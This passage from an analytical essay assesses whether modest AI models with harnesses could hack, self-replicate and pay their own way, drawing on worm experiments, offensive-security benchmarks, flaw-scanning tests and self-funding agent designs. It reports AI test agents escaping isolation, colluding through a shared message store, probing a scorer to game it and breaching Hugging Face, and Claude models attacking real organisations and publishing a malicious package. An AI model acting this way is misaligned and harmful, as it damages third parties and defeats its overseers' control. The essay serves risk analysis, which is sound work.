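Zhou and Freeman also tested two ways a harness could help a small model without changing it. In one, a Qwen3.5-9B agent that got stuck left notes for its successor about the errors it had met and the fixes it had tried. The first generation succeeded at setting up a model 45% of the time. Later generations, which had their predecessors' notes, succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time.

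These notes raised the chance of success, which a plain retry does not do. The difference becomes large when an agent has to repeat the task. It would get eight installations right in a row about once in 600 tries at a 45% success rate, compared with one time in four at 84%. Such notes are especially useful to a worm, because it repeatedly meets the same kinds of device and its copies can share what they learn. They help less in an attack on one unusual network, where most of the problems are new.

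In the other test, the small model could ask Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, for advice. 华尔街见闻 reports that this didn't help at all, because when something complicated went wrong, the small model couldn't work out what to ask. This counts against Guan and colleagues' hypothesis that small models mainly lack knowledge, since the knowledge was available on request but the small model couldn't diagnose its problem well enough to use it. The Toronto harness avoided this difficulty by controlling what information the model received and when.

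### Was the test too easy?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, dismissed the research the day after Anthropic published it. According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the connection to the target machines, which the researchers had "deliberately left unauthenticated", required no password. Kurtzer added that even with these advantages, the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline".

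The first two objections are strong against any suggestion that a model would start spreading on its own initiative. For deliberate misuse, though, the parts of the set-up they concern are realistic, because a criminal would also launch the agent and tell it to spread.

The missing password is a more serious problem, because it removed the break-in from the chain. According to Saxton, Zhou and Freeman accept that this makes their results an upper bound. Some real devices are almost as open. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked gadgets, grew to more than two million devices, most of them cheap television boxes and routers of the kind Zhou and Freeman had in mind. For other devices, how much the extra step matters depends on whether the worm can retry it. If the break-in worked half the time and the worm got one attempt at each device, its chance of taking seven new devices in a row would be below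 1%, even if every other step were perfect. If the worm could keep trying without anyone noticing, it would need only two attempts at each break-in on average.

Kurtzer is right about the headline. Its claim about small models running on household gadgets is a forecast, since no small model in the experiment completed the task. The experiment showed that a model of about 750 billion parameters could do it under easy conditions.

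Zhou and Freeman expect models of 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Self-copying agents based on small models might follow soon after. It is only early December, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong. Until a small model passes the same test, the October results are the ones to rely on.

The date is plausible given how quickly earlier abilities reached small models. Alibaba took seven months to go from a large model to an equally good one that runs on a gaming card, and seven months after GLM-5.2's release is January 2027. Osman's forecast for the same step is almost a year later. There is also reason to expect some delay on this test, because general scores consist largely of separate questions, whereas the small models failed at joining steps they could already do one at a time. As p^n implies,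 a model can come close to another on single steps well before it comes close on a long sequence of them.

Even if a small model does match GLM-5.2, a worm also has to make copies faster than defenders remove them. Zhou and Freeman compare this to an epidemic, which dies out if each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If a copy gets k attempts before somebody removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability P, it produces kP new copies on average. Growth would take two attempts per copy at Palisade's 81% success rate for Opus 4.6, and four at the small Qwen model's 33%. A modest model could therefore spread wherever owners are slow to react, as most owners of television boxes are. However, even a compressed model takes up several gigabytes, and an internet company could notice a television box suddenly sending that much data.

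### Long attacks on complete networks

GLM-5.2 completed the replication test, but it failed all the long attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports three sets of tests that the company ran on its own copy of the model.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Tasks | Solve a bounded technical problem | Three solved that required several stages and a change of approach, with useful partial progress on others |
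| CyScenarioBench | Carry an attack through many stages, each depending on the last | None solved |
| FrontierCyber | Look for weaknesses in real software with an open-ended goal | None solved |

On the bounded problems, GLM-5.2 showed about the same technical depth as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the long scenarios, it often surveyed the target or completed an early stage of the break-in, then failed to carry that progress through the later stages. The three closed models did better in these scenarios. Irregular concludes that GLM-5.2's main weakness is sustaining a long attack, not the sophistication of its techniques.

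Two models that look alike on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones, because each added step is another chance to fail. If one model succeeds at 97% of steps and the other at 90%, a test with a few dozen single-step problems would not reliably distinguish them. Over 30 steps without retries, the first finishes 40% of the time and the second 4%. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 is therefore compatible with Irregular's results, to the extent that CAISI's benchmarks consist of shorter problems.

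Accumulated small errors may not be the whole explanation. GLM-5.2 might also lose track of its plan as the record of its actions grows, in which case p falls as the task goes on. Irregular's description of early progress followed by failure fits either explanation, but the remedies differ. A harness can deal with the loss of a plan by keeping notes and restating the goal, as the Toronto one did. It can do less about occasional mistakes throughout the task, unless it can check each step and allow another try.

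The success in Anthropic's test and the failures in Irregular's are easier to reconcile. The eight Android devices ran the same software, so the agent had to solve one fairly short problem and then repeat the solution. It faced no penalty for failed attempts and did not have to break in, which is the most uncertain step. In Irregular's scenarios, each stage depended on the one before, and solving one stage was little help with the next. In terms of p^n, reaching eight machines may therefore be a much shorter task than breaking into one network.

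Closed models from leading developers can fail at long attacks too. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI specialised for programming, reports that the model did well on individual security skills but also completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios.

GLM-5.3 may do better, but its reported test scores don't show whether it can finish a long attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it came third behind those two among the models that Z.ai tested. Both are mainly tests of bounded skills, on which GLM-5.2 had already kept up with closed models.

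AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative because it used whole simulated networks. Kimi lagged by about five months there, which suggests that the largest open-weight models no longer fall far behind on long attacks, but Kimi is not a modest-sized model. The best results for models that fit on one GPU are still Qwen3.6-27B's one success in three against deliberately vulnerable web applications and the Toronto worm's week-long run, in which it could retry without penalty.

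## Weak targets, strong targets and the discovery of unknown flaws

The Toronto worm and Palisade's agents attacked machines on which researchers had planted weaknesses. Premise 3 of the scaffolding argument is that many real targets are weak enough for a modest model to break into. Whether that is true depends on how much the model has to work out for itself. People debating AI hacking often conflate three tasks that require very different amounts of skill.

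| Task | What the agent starts with | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw | A published flaw or repair, or a common mistake such as a default password | How to make an attack work on this machine |
| Recognising a flaw | A short piece of code that contains one | What is wrong with the code, and how serious it is |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw | A whole program, or only access to a running system | Where to look, which suspicions are real, and how to build an attack from one |

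Finding an unknown flaw can be easier than exploiting a known one. Building an attack on a modern browser from a published patch can be harder than recognising an obvious mistake in one page of code, and a small company's website that no expert has ever examined may contain unknown flaws that are easy to find.

### Using a known flaw

When a software company publishes a security patch, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack machines that haven't installed the patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested six Claude models on this kind of attack with their safeguards switched off. The models received 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs programs in web pages. They first had to crash the unpatched version, to prove they had located the flaw, and then turn the crash into a working exploit.

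Claude Opus 4.8 produced crashes for 11 of the repairs and exploits for 2, while Mythos Preview produced 14 crashes and 8 exploits. On 21 repairs to the core of Windows, tested without the source code, Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and Mythos Preview 18. Only Mythos Preview got from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine, which it did for 8 of the flaws at about $2,000 each. The models differed much more in exploiting known flaws than in locating them.

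In the spring of 2026, exploiting even some known flaws required the best model available if the software was well built and nobody had published an attack. A few months later, people could download GLM-5.3, which also built working attacks on Firefox. A much weaker model can be enough once somebody publishes instructions, as the Toronto worm's small model showed.

Many break-ins target software less carefully built than Firefox. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar tested open and closed models on 54 deliberately vulnerable websites, without giving them source code or hints. Four open-weight models between them broke into 52, and Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.8 broke into 48. Koyalwar, who works for the security company ProjectDiscovery, considers that difference too small to mean anything. The agents mostly guessed the type of flaw at once because it resembled familiar ones. Of 54 failures,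 only one came from not finding the flaw, and in 46 the agent attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. The Toronto worm's model failed in much the same way.

The best single open model, Kimi K3, broke into 45 of the sites, but it needs a rack of data-centre hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that "straightforward, workaday hacking" no longer requires a frontier model. It describes an attacker who gave Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them fill in the technical steps, and it thinks Qwen 3.6, running on the attacker's own machine, would now do as well. This is a judgement rather than a test result, but it fits what Palisade found for the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6.

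### Anthropic's claim of a leap

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on 7 April that the new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers had the model search software that experts had examined for decades. Almost all the easy flaws in such programs are gone, so the remaining ones are a good test. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and built an exploit that gave an attacker with no login complete control of the machine.

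The evidence for a leap comes from comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. They also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

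A better harness doesn't explain this, because Carlini and colleagues had used the same simple harness with earlier models. They put the model in a sealed environment with the program and its source code, and gave it about a paragraph of instructions to find a flaw. They assigned each copy of the model a different file to focus on, starting with the files Claude had rated most likely to contain flaws, and had a final copy check the reports.

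The search was still expensive. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Anthropic sells access to the model, and at the time the company could describe fewer than 1% of the flaws because the rest had not yet been fixed.

In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described Anthropic's concern more specifically in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but Anthropic was mainly worried that it could turn them into the parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete one. A reply to Anthropic therefore has to address searching for flaws and exploiting them, as well as recognising them.

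### What AISLE's small models were given

AISLE's reply dealt mainly with recognising flaws. Fort showed eight models the flawed part of FreeBSD, and all eight recognised the flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The models received the single function that contained the flaw, along with an explanation of what it did and which of its inputs came from the network. Fort reasons that a well-designed harness would isolate the relevant code in this way. But in this test Fort had already picked the function out of a kernel with millions of lines of code, which the harness would have to do itself. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a LessWrong discussion of the result, compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, when the hard part is finding the needle in a haystack.

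The original test also didn't count false alarms. After a reader pointed this out, Fort gave six of the models both the flawed function and the repaired one, three times each. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired one. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but three runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

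In a search for flaws, a model with a high false-alarm rate produces far more false reports than real ones, because most code is sound. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but raises a false alarm on two thirds of the others produces about 6,660 false reports, so only one report in 667 is real. This example exaggerates the problem, because the two-thirds rate was measured on repaired functions, which look more suspicious than ordinary code. But even at a false-alarm rate of 5%, only one report in 51 would be real.

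The models also did much worse on a subtler flaw, in OpenBSD. Only one of the eight, GPT-OSS-120b, worked it out completely. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, labelled the OpenBSD code safe. None of the models suggested the method Mythos Preview had used to get round one obstacle in building the FreeBSD exploit. Several suggested other methods that looked plausible, but nobody tested them. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw by themselves.

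AISLE has a commercial interest in emphasizing the importance of the system around the model. As of April, outsiders had confirmed more than 180 of the flaws it found, and AISLE later said it had matched Mythos on flaws found in FreeBSD. But its product uses a range of models, including Anthropic's. Its record is evidence that a good system finds unknown flaws without Mythos, though it is little evidence of whether a small model would be enough inside that system.

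### Searching a whole kernel with a small model

Fort then tried the harder task in *System Over Model*, which describes a simple scanner that sends every file of a program to a cheap model. The model writes a short briefing on the file, looks for flaws using prompts that contain expert advice, and reviews its own findings several times. The scanner does not run the code or decide where to look next.

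Fort used three open-weight models in both experiments on the FreeBSD flaw, running each model three times. In the second experiment, the models had to find the flaw in a 1,653-line file.

| Model | Found the flaw, function alone | False alarms, function alone | Found the flaw, whole file in the scanner | False alarms, whole file in the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
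| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

False alarms about this flaw fell from four in nine to one in nine, but successful detections also fell, from nine to six. The harness partly made up for the models' poor judgement while they worked on a much longer piece of code.

Fort next ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, over the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the model reviewed its own findings. Fort used coding assistants to check the 30 to 40 that the scanner rated highest, but did not name the models behind the assistants. Several of the flaws were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. Together, all the scans and tests cost less than $100.

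This shows that a small model can discover flaws in a heavily examined program, not just recognize them. But people and possibly stronger models separated the real flaws from the rest of its reports. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full product found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner also only reports flaws, while an attacker has to exploit them too.

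An outside test gives a better idea of how much checking remains. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card. At first, neither reported the famous flaw. One had hallucinated a safety check, and the other had recognised the flaw in only one of three reviews. In repeated runs on the relevant file, one model found it in 17 of 17 attempts and the other in 11 of 14.

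False alarms were the more lasting problem. Clearbluejar read all 30 findings that survived the first scan and found one real defect, which was not the famous flaw. Adding a stage in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate test, that stage kept the famous flaw in all five trials. Clearbluejar teaches courses on building such systems, but published the code and results.

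An agent working alone would have to do this checking itself. It could try to exploit each candidate and discard the failures, but weaker models did worst at exploiting flaws in the tests by Xiao and colleagues. Finding flaws in a large program is hard even for the best models. On Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which uses a secret collection of code, the best run found 30.7% of the flaws, and 20 of the 25 runs found less than 20%. Vercel, which makes a scanning tool, reports that frontier models still scored highest.

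### Cheaper models with more attempts

An attacker's budget can matter more than a model's skill on any one attempt. XBOW tests models on real web applications in which it has previously found flaws, mostly without giving the models the source code. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* reports that Mythos was still the strongest and that GLM-5.2 performed like a leading closed model of several months earlier, but was cheap enough to run for longer. XBOW's Ziegler similarly said in CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models now overtake the frontier one when given more time, but could not half a year earlier.

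A simple calculation shows why extra attempts can suddenly start to pay. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

Suppose an attempt with a frontier model costs $20 and succeeds 60% of the time, while one with a cheap model costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time. For $20, the cheap model gets 20 attempts and has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If its success rate were 0.1%, that chance would be 2%. A low price can therefore make up for a modest success rate, but not for one close to zero. XBOW's account suggests that open models went from a near-zero success rate to a modest one within six months.

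The length of a run changes the ranking among expensive models too. In a later comparison, XBOW found that Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, eventually solved about 93% of the test flaws, slightly more than Mythos or GPT-5.5, although both of those did better in short runs. XBOW sells automated security testing and chooses models for it, so it has practical experience of the trade-off. However, its tests do not penalise an agent for failed attempts that alert defenders would notice and act on.

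*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes a test of ten scenarios based on flaws that Lebovic's team had found in real systems. One flaw allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large American bank. Since the flaws are not public, a model can't have memorised them. Qwen 3.6 35B, which can run on a laptop when compressed, regularly beat Opus 4.6 in some of the scenarios. The previous generation of small Qwen models couldn't complete the test at all.

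Lebovic cautions that the small model is not a general replacement for Opus, and newer closed models did better than the best open one. Still, Opus 4.6 had been among the leading models two months before. A modest model can therefore sometimes find a flaw that nobody has published. The flaws in Lebovic's test were in individual organisations' systems, which far fewer people had examined than the FreeBSD kernel. How thoroughly others have searched a target seems to matter more than whether its flaws are public.

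### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The main example supporting the capability claim is a break-in that AI agents carried out without being told to. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent is given a flaw and has to build a working attack from it. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products and kept the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. The break-in involved two of the several models being tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI (2026) described as even more capable.

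According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the store from which they downloaded software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

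| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 9 July | An agent takes over the machine hosting its isolated environment, then reaches the internet through an unknown flaw in Artifactory |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents upload datasets that exploit flaws in Hugging Face's servers, first to read secrets and then to run commands |
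| 12 July | Agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers, less than 13 hours after controlling a single server process |
| 13 July | Agents use a stolen key to enter Hugging Face's private code repositories |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, having detected and stopped the intrusion, makes it public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own agents |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counts at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. The agents had no source code for Hugging Face's servers and had to learn how the servers worked as they went.

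OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. Investigators from METR, and one from the research group Redwood Research, analysed the messages and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes. As METR understands it, OpenAI had built no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

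### Did the intrusion need a frontier model?

The research model found most of the ways in and carried out the main chain of attacks, while agents running GPT-5.6 Sol mostly repeated what this stronger model had worked out. One reproduced an exploit on another server but failed to get further access, and others used credentials from the message board to read small amounts of data. The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the best models of the time, so a much weaker model would have been unlikely to lead the attack.

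Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered several unknown flaws on FrontierCyber, while GLM-5.2 solved nothing. In July, Epoch AI judged that open-weight models were not yet capable of an attack at this level.

But OpenAI did not run the experiment with a weaker model, and the agents benefited greatly from huge computing budgets, credentials that people had carelessly published, and a message board that served as a shared memory. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The defenders also made mistakes. On 27 June, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised an alarm about agents probing the network, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company changed its alerts after the attack so that a serious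 one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

Cooperation between agents can greatly increase the number of flaws a given model finds. CyberScoop describes an experiment in which Anthropic set agents running Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 to search 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws. A group that shared information found 266, but used about four times as many tokens. Both models were at or near the frontier, so the experiment doesn't show that cooperation can replace a strong model.

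In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that the harness and instructions from its commercial products could make the models over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This supports the view that an agent's surroundings determine much of the danger from accidents. It isn't evidence about whether a modest model could have done the hacking, because the harness changed the agents' willingness to attack, not their ability.

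The intrusion is therefore strong evidence that discovering several unknown flaws and combining them against a competent company required a frontier model in July 2026. More models will soon reach that level. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, although those don't test the discovery of new flaws in mature software. Exploits are also easier to reuse than to discover. Other agents repeated the attacks after reading about them on the message board. A weaker model can therefore use an exploit it could not have discovered, until the target repairs the flaw.

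### Three break-ins through simple weaknesses

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were solving exercises that required retrieving a piece of text hidden in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

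- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- **Mythos 5** published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python language. In about an hour, 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further in.
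- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the fictional one, and broke into one company's application by reading credentials from an exposed page and using a common, well-known type of flaw.

Anthropic says Claude used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and found no complex flaws. None of the models had to break out of its test environment, whereas OpenAI's agents needed an unknown flaw to do so. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It also withdrew its suggestion that the models had simply believed the targets were simulated, concluding instead that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it.

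These are the kinds of weakness that premise 3 requires, and small models had already exploited similar ones in the Toronto experiment. The incidents don't prove that a small model would have succeeded, because all the models involved were large closed ones and each run took between 10 and 34 hours of work. Mythos 5 made many failed attempts to obtain a phone number and an email address before it could publish its package. A modest model might well have lost track at that stage, even though no single step required an unknown flaw.

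The research model's scan of 9,000 targets shows how easily an agent can look for weak ones when the victim's identity doesn't matter. Checking for an exposed page or a default password takes so little effort that finding one weak system in 9,000 would be enough. Weak targets may also give an attacker a lot of time. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and when Anthropic contacted the organisations in late July, neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

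## Agents that copy themselves and pay their own way

OpenAI paid for the computers its agents used to attack Hugging Face. An agent without a sponsor has to get its own money and computing power to satisfy premise 4 of the scaffolding argument. How much it needs depends on what it has to copy to spread.

### Copying the files and leaving the model behind

An agent that copies a model's parameters has to move a huge file and find a machine that can run it. An OpenClaw agent can avoid both problems through agent-file replication, which means copying only the text files that distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. These files contain its instructions and describe its personality, and they total about 50 kilobytes. Anyone can download the rest of OpenClaw for free, and the agent keeps calling a model on its provider's servers.

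Suppose an owner asks an agent to set up a copy of itself. The agent uses the owner's login at a hosting company to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, sends over its files and starts the program. The copy has the same instructions and needs only a paid account with a model provider. A home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would send the files in 0.04 seconds. If the agent also had to copy a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, it would have to send a terabyte, which would take more than nine days on the same connection.

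AISI's *RepliBench* already included this kind of replication in April 2025, but the idea became better known in March 2026 through the essay on agents that spread by copying the files that define them. The essay's author, who later credited RepliBench, compares such agents to computer viruses, which are costly and hard to eradicate, but considers them much less dangerous than a model that can exfiltrate its own weights.

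The author also worries that agents could evolve. Agents can rewrite their own files, and the versions that spread best would become the most common even if nobody intended it. But in a reply to readers, the author noted that many evolutionary lineages die out, and put the chance of such agents causing serious harm in 2026 at under 20%, not counting scams that people start.

### The model still costs money

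Readers mainly objected that although copying the files is easy, paying for the model is not. One reader, who used an OpenClaw agent for research, wrote that it was effective only with Claude Opus 4.6, then a frontier model and expensive to run. The agent was also passive and usually asked permission before acting. The essay's author mostly agreed, and thought that only the most capable models could keep an agent working for long.

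If they are right, agent-file replication is poor evidence for the scaffolding claim. The copy's server can be very cheap because it runs only the harness, but the agent's decisions come from whatever model it can pay for, which may be a frontier model.

The same reader expected the danger to grow within six to nine months, once open models matched Opus 4.6. That forecast was about right. By November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched, on general benchmarks, a closed model seven months newer than Opus 4.6. But Kimi needs data-centre hardware, so a runaway agent would still have to buy access from a hosting company, though perhaps for less than a closed model would cost.

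### When an agent breaks even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to survive without a sponsor. It becomes self-funding when its expected income over some period at least covers its costs:

income ≥ model calls + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Even then, whoever controls its server or account can switch it off. To survive that, the agent has to save enough money to start copies elsewhere, and start them faster than people remove them.

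A cheap model can meet the break-even condition where an expensive one fails, or the reverse. Let n be the number of jobs an agent attempts each day, s the share that clients accept, v the payment for an accepted job, c the cost of the model calls for one attempt, and h the daily cost of the server. The agent's daily surplus is

n(sv − c) − h.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten small online jobs a day, and each accepted job pays $10. The figures are invented.

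| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per attempt | $0.30 | $5 |
| Share of jobs accepted | 5% | 60% |
| Daily income | $5 | $60 |
| Daily cost of model calls | $3 | $50 |
| Daily cost of the server | $1 | $1 |
| Daily surplus | $1 | $9 |
| Days to save $90 for a new copy | 90 | 10 |

The cheap agent needs clients to accept 4% of its work to break even, while the expensive one needs 51%. If competition pushes the payment down to $8, the cheap agent still breaks even and the expensive one loses $3 a day. A cheap model can therefore be better at surviving, even though it fails at nearly all its tasks.

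But the expensive agent is better at spreading. Suppose somebody shuts down each copy after 30 days on average. The expensive agent can pay for three new copies in that time, so its numbers grow. The cheap agent can pay for only a third of a copy, so it dies out even though every copy made a profit. The cheap agent also disappoints 19 clients out of 20, and a marketplace would probably ban it well before the 30 days ended. Unreliable models have the same weakness in long attacks, where failures attract attention.

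Breaking even on average isn't enough either, because a run of bad days can use up an agent's money. Suppose its balance rises by $1 on a good day and falls by $1 on a bad one, and each day is good with probability p. If p is above one half, an agent that starts with b dollars eventually goes broke with probability

((1 − p)/p)^b.

At p = 0.55, an agent that starts with $5 has a 37% chance of going broke, and one that starts with $20 has a 2% chance. At p = 0.5, an agent breaks even on average and will eventually go broke however much it starts with. Starting a copy uses up the parent's savings, which makes the parent more likely to go broke. If the agent with $20 gives half to a copy at p = 0.55, each has a 13% chance of going broke.

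### Money from an owner

Spending an owner's money takes the least skill. The owner may have given the agent a card number or left a browser logged in to a payment account, and some hosting companies offer small servers for free. An agent could use these to start a few copies of itself, by accident or on bad instructions, and the copies could run until the owner notices the bill.

In February 2026 Sigil Wen, who is building a company called Conway, announced Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source harness for an agent meant to run without an owner's money. On its first run the agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet, which it uses to pay for servers and model calls. It starts with a frontier model, then switches to a cheaper one and drops inessential tasks when its balance gets low. At zero it stops, following a rule in the documentation: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." A successful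 agent can copy itself by renting a new server, putting money in the copy's wallet and starting it. Bankless points out that none of the main components was new, since agents already had wallets and a way to make payments.

Switching to a cheaper model helps only if the agent can still earn money with it. In the example above, the switch would keep an agent running when jobs pay $8. If the cheaper model's work were never acceptable, the agent would still run out of money, but more slowly. The documentation lists no earnings for any of these agents, and it includes a command for their creators to send them money. The agents are not allowed to change their rules against fraud and spam, but a person who copies the open-source code can remove them.

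Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected the same month. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that he said an agent running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is not sovereign. He also warned that the project lengthens the "feedback distance between humans and AIs", which raises the risk of an irreversible outcome once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains his point about sovereignty by noting that the payments may be decentralised while the model is not.

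That part of Buterin's criticism is the same as the readers' objection to agent-file replication. Conway also offered Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, so its agents did not depend entirely on the American developers. But the agents still had to buy access from a company that ran the model.

Owners may also support agents for profit. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements where the copies share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. They expect these to appear before fully independent agents do, because the developer gains from them. An agent that pays its developer has to earn more than one that keeps everything, but the developer has a reason to rescue it when it runs short of money.

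### Holding money without a bank

An agent with no owner needs somewhere to keep its money, but banks check their customers' identity. RepliBench tested this in 2025 with simulated services. Models could handle cryptocurrency transactions, but all of them failed a simple identity check. The check required a photograph of a face and a made-up identity card with a matching picture. Some models tried to draw the card with a few lines of code. AISI expected better image generators to improve these results quickly.

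AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports rapid improvement in the wider set of skills. On 11 of the RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power. The tasks were simplified, and real services can be harder, as Claude Mythos 5's trouble getting a phone number suggests.

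Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid the identity check altogether. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this makes cryptocurrency more dangerous to an agent's victims than ordinary money. Much of their argument concerns smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. They trace the danger to four features of the technology. They don't sort these features by how capable an agent has to be to use them, but their descriptions suggest the following.

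| Feature | What it gives an agent | Skill required |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No bank can freeze its coins or stop its payments | Almost none to hold coins, more to exchange them for ordinary money unnoticed |
| Immutability | Nobody can reverse a payment or delete a published contract | None, and the agent's own mistakes are permanent too |
| Pseudonymity | Its address has no name attached | None to get an address, much more to hide a trail of payments |
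| Exchange without trust | A contract pays strangers automatically when they do what it specifies | Enough to write a working contract and find people willing to take part |

Marino and Juels identify three new ways these features could lead to harm. "Autonomy" means that nobody may be able to stop an agent's payments or contracts. "Anonymity" means that nobody may be able to trace them to the agent, and "automaticity" means that the agent can hire helpers who have no reason to trust it. In their main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent publishes a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. The contract could keep taking victims' money after someone shuts the agent down.

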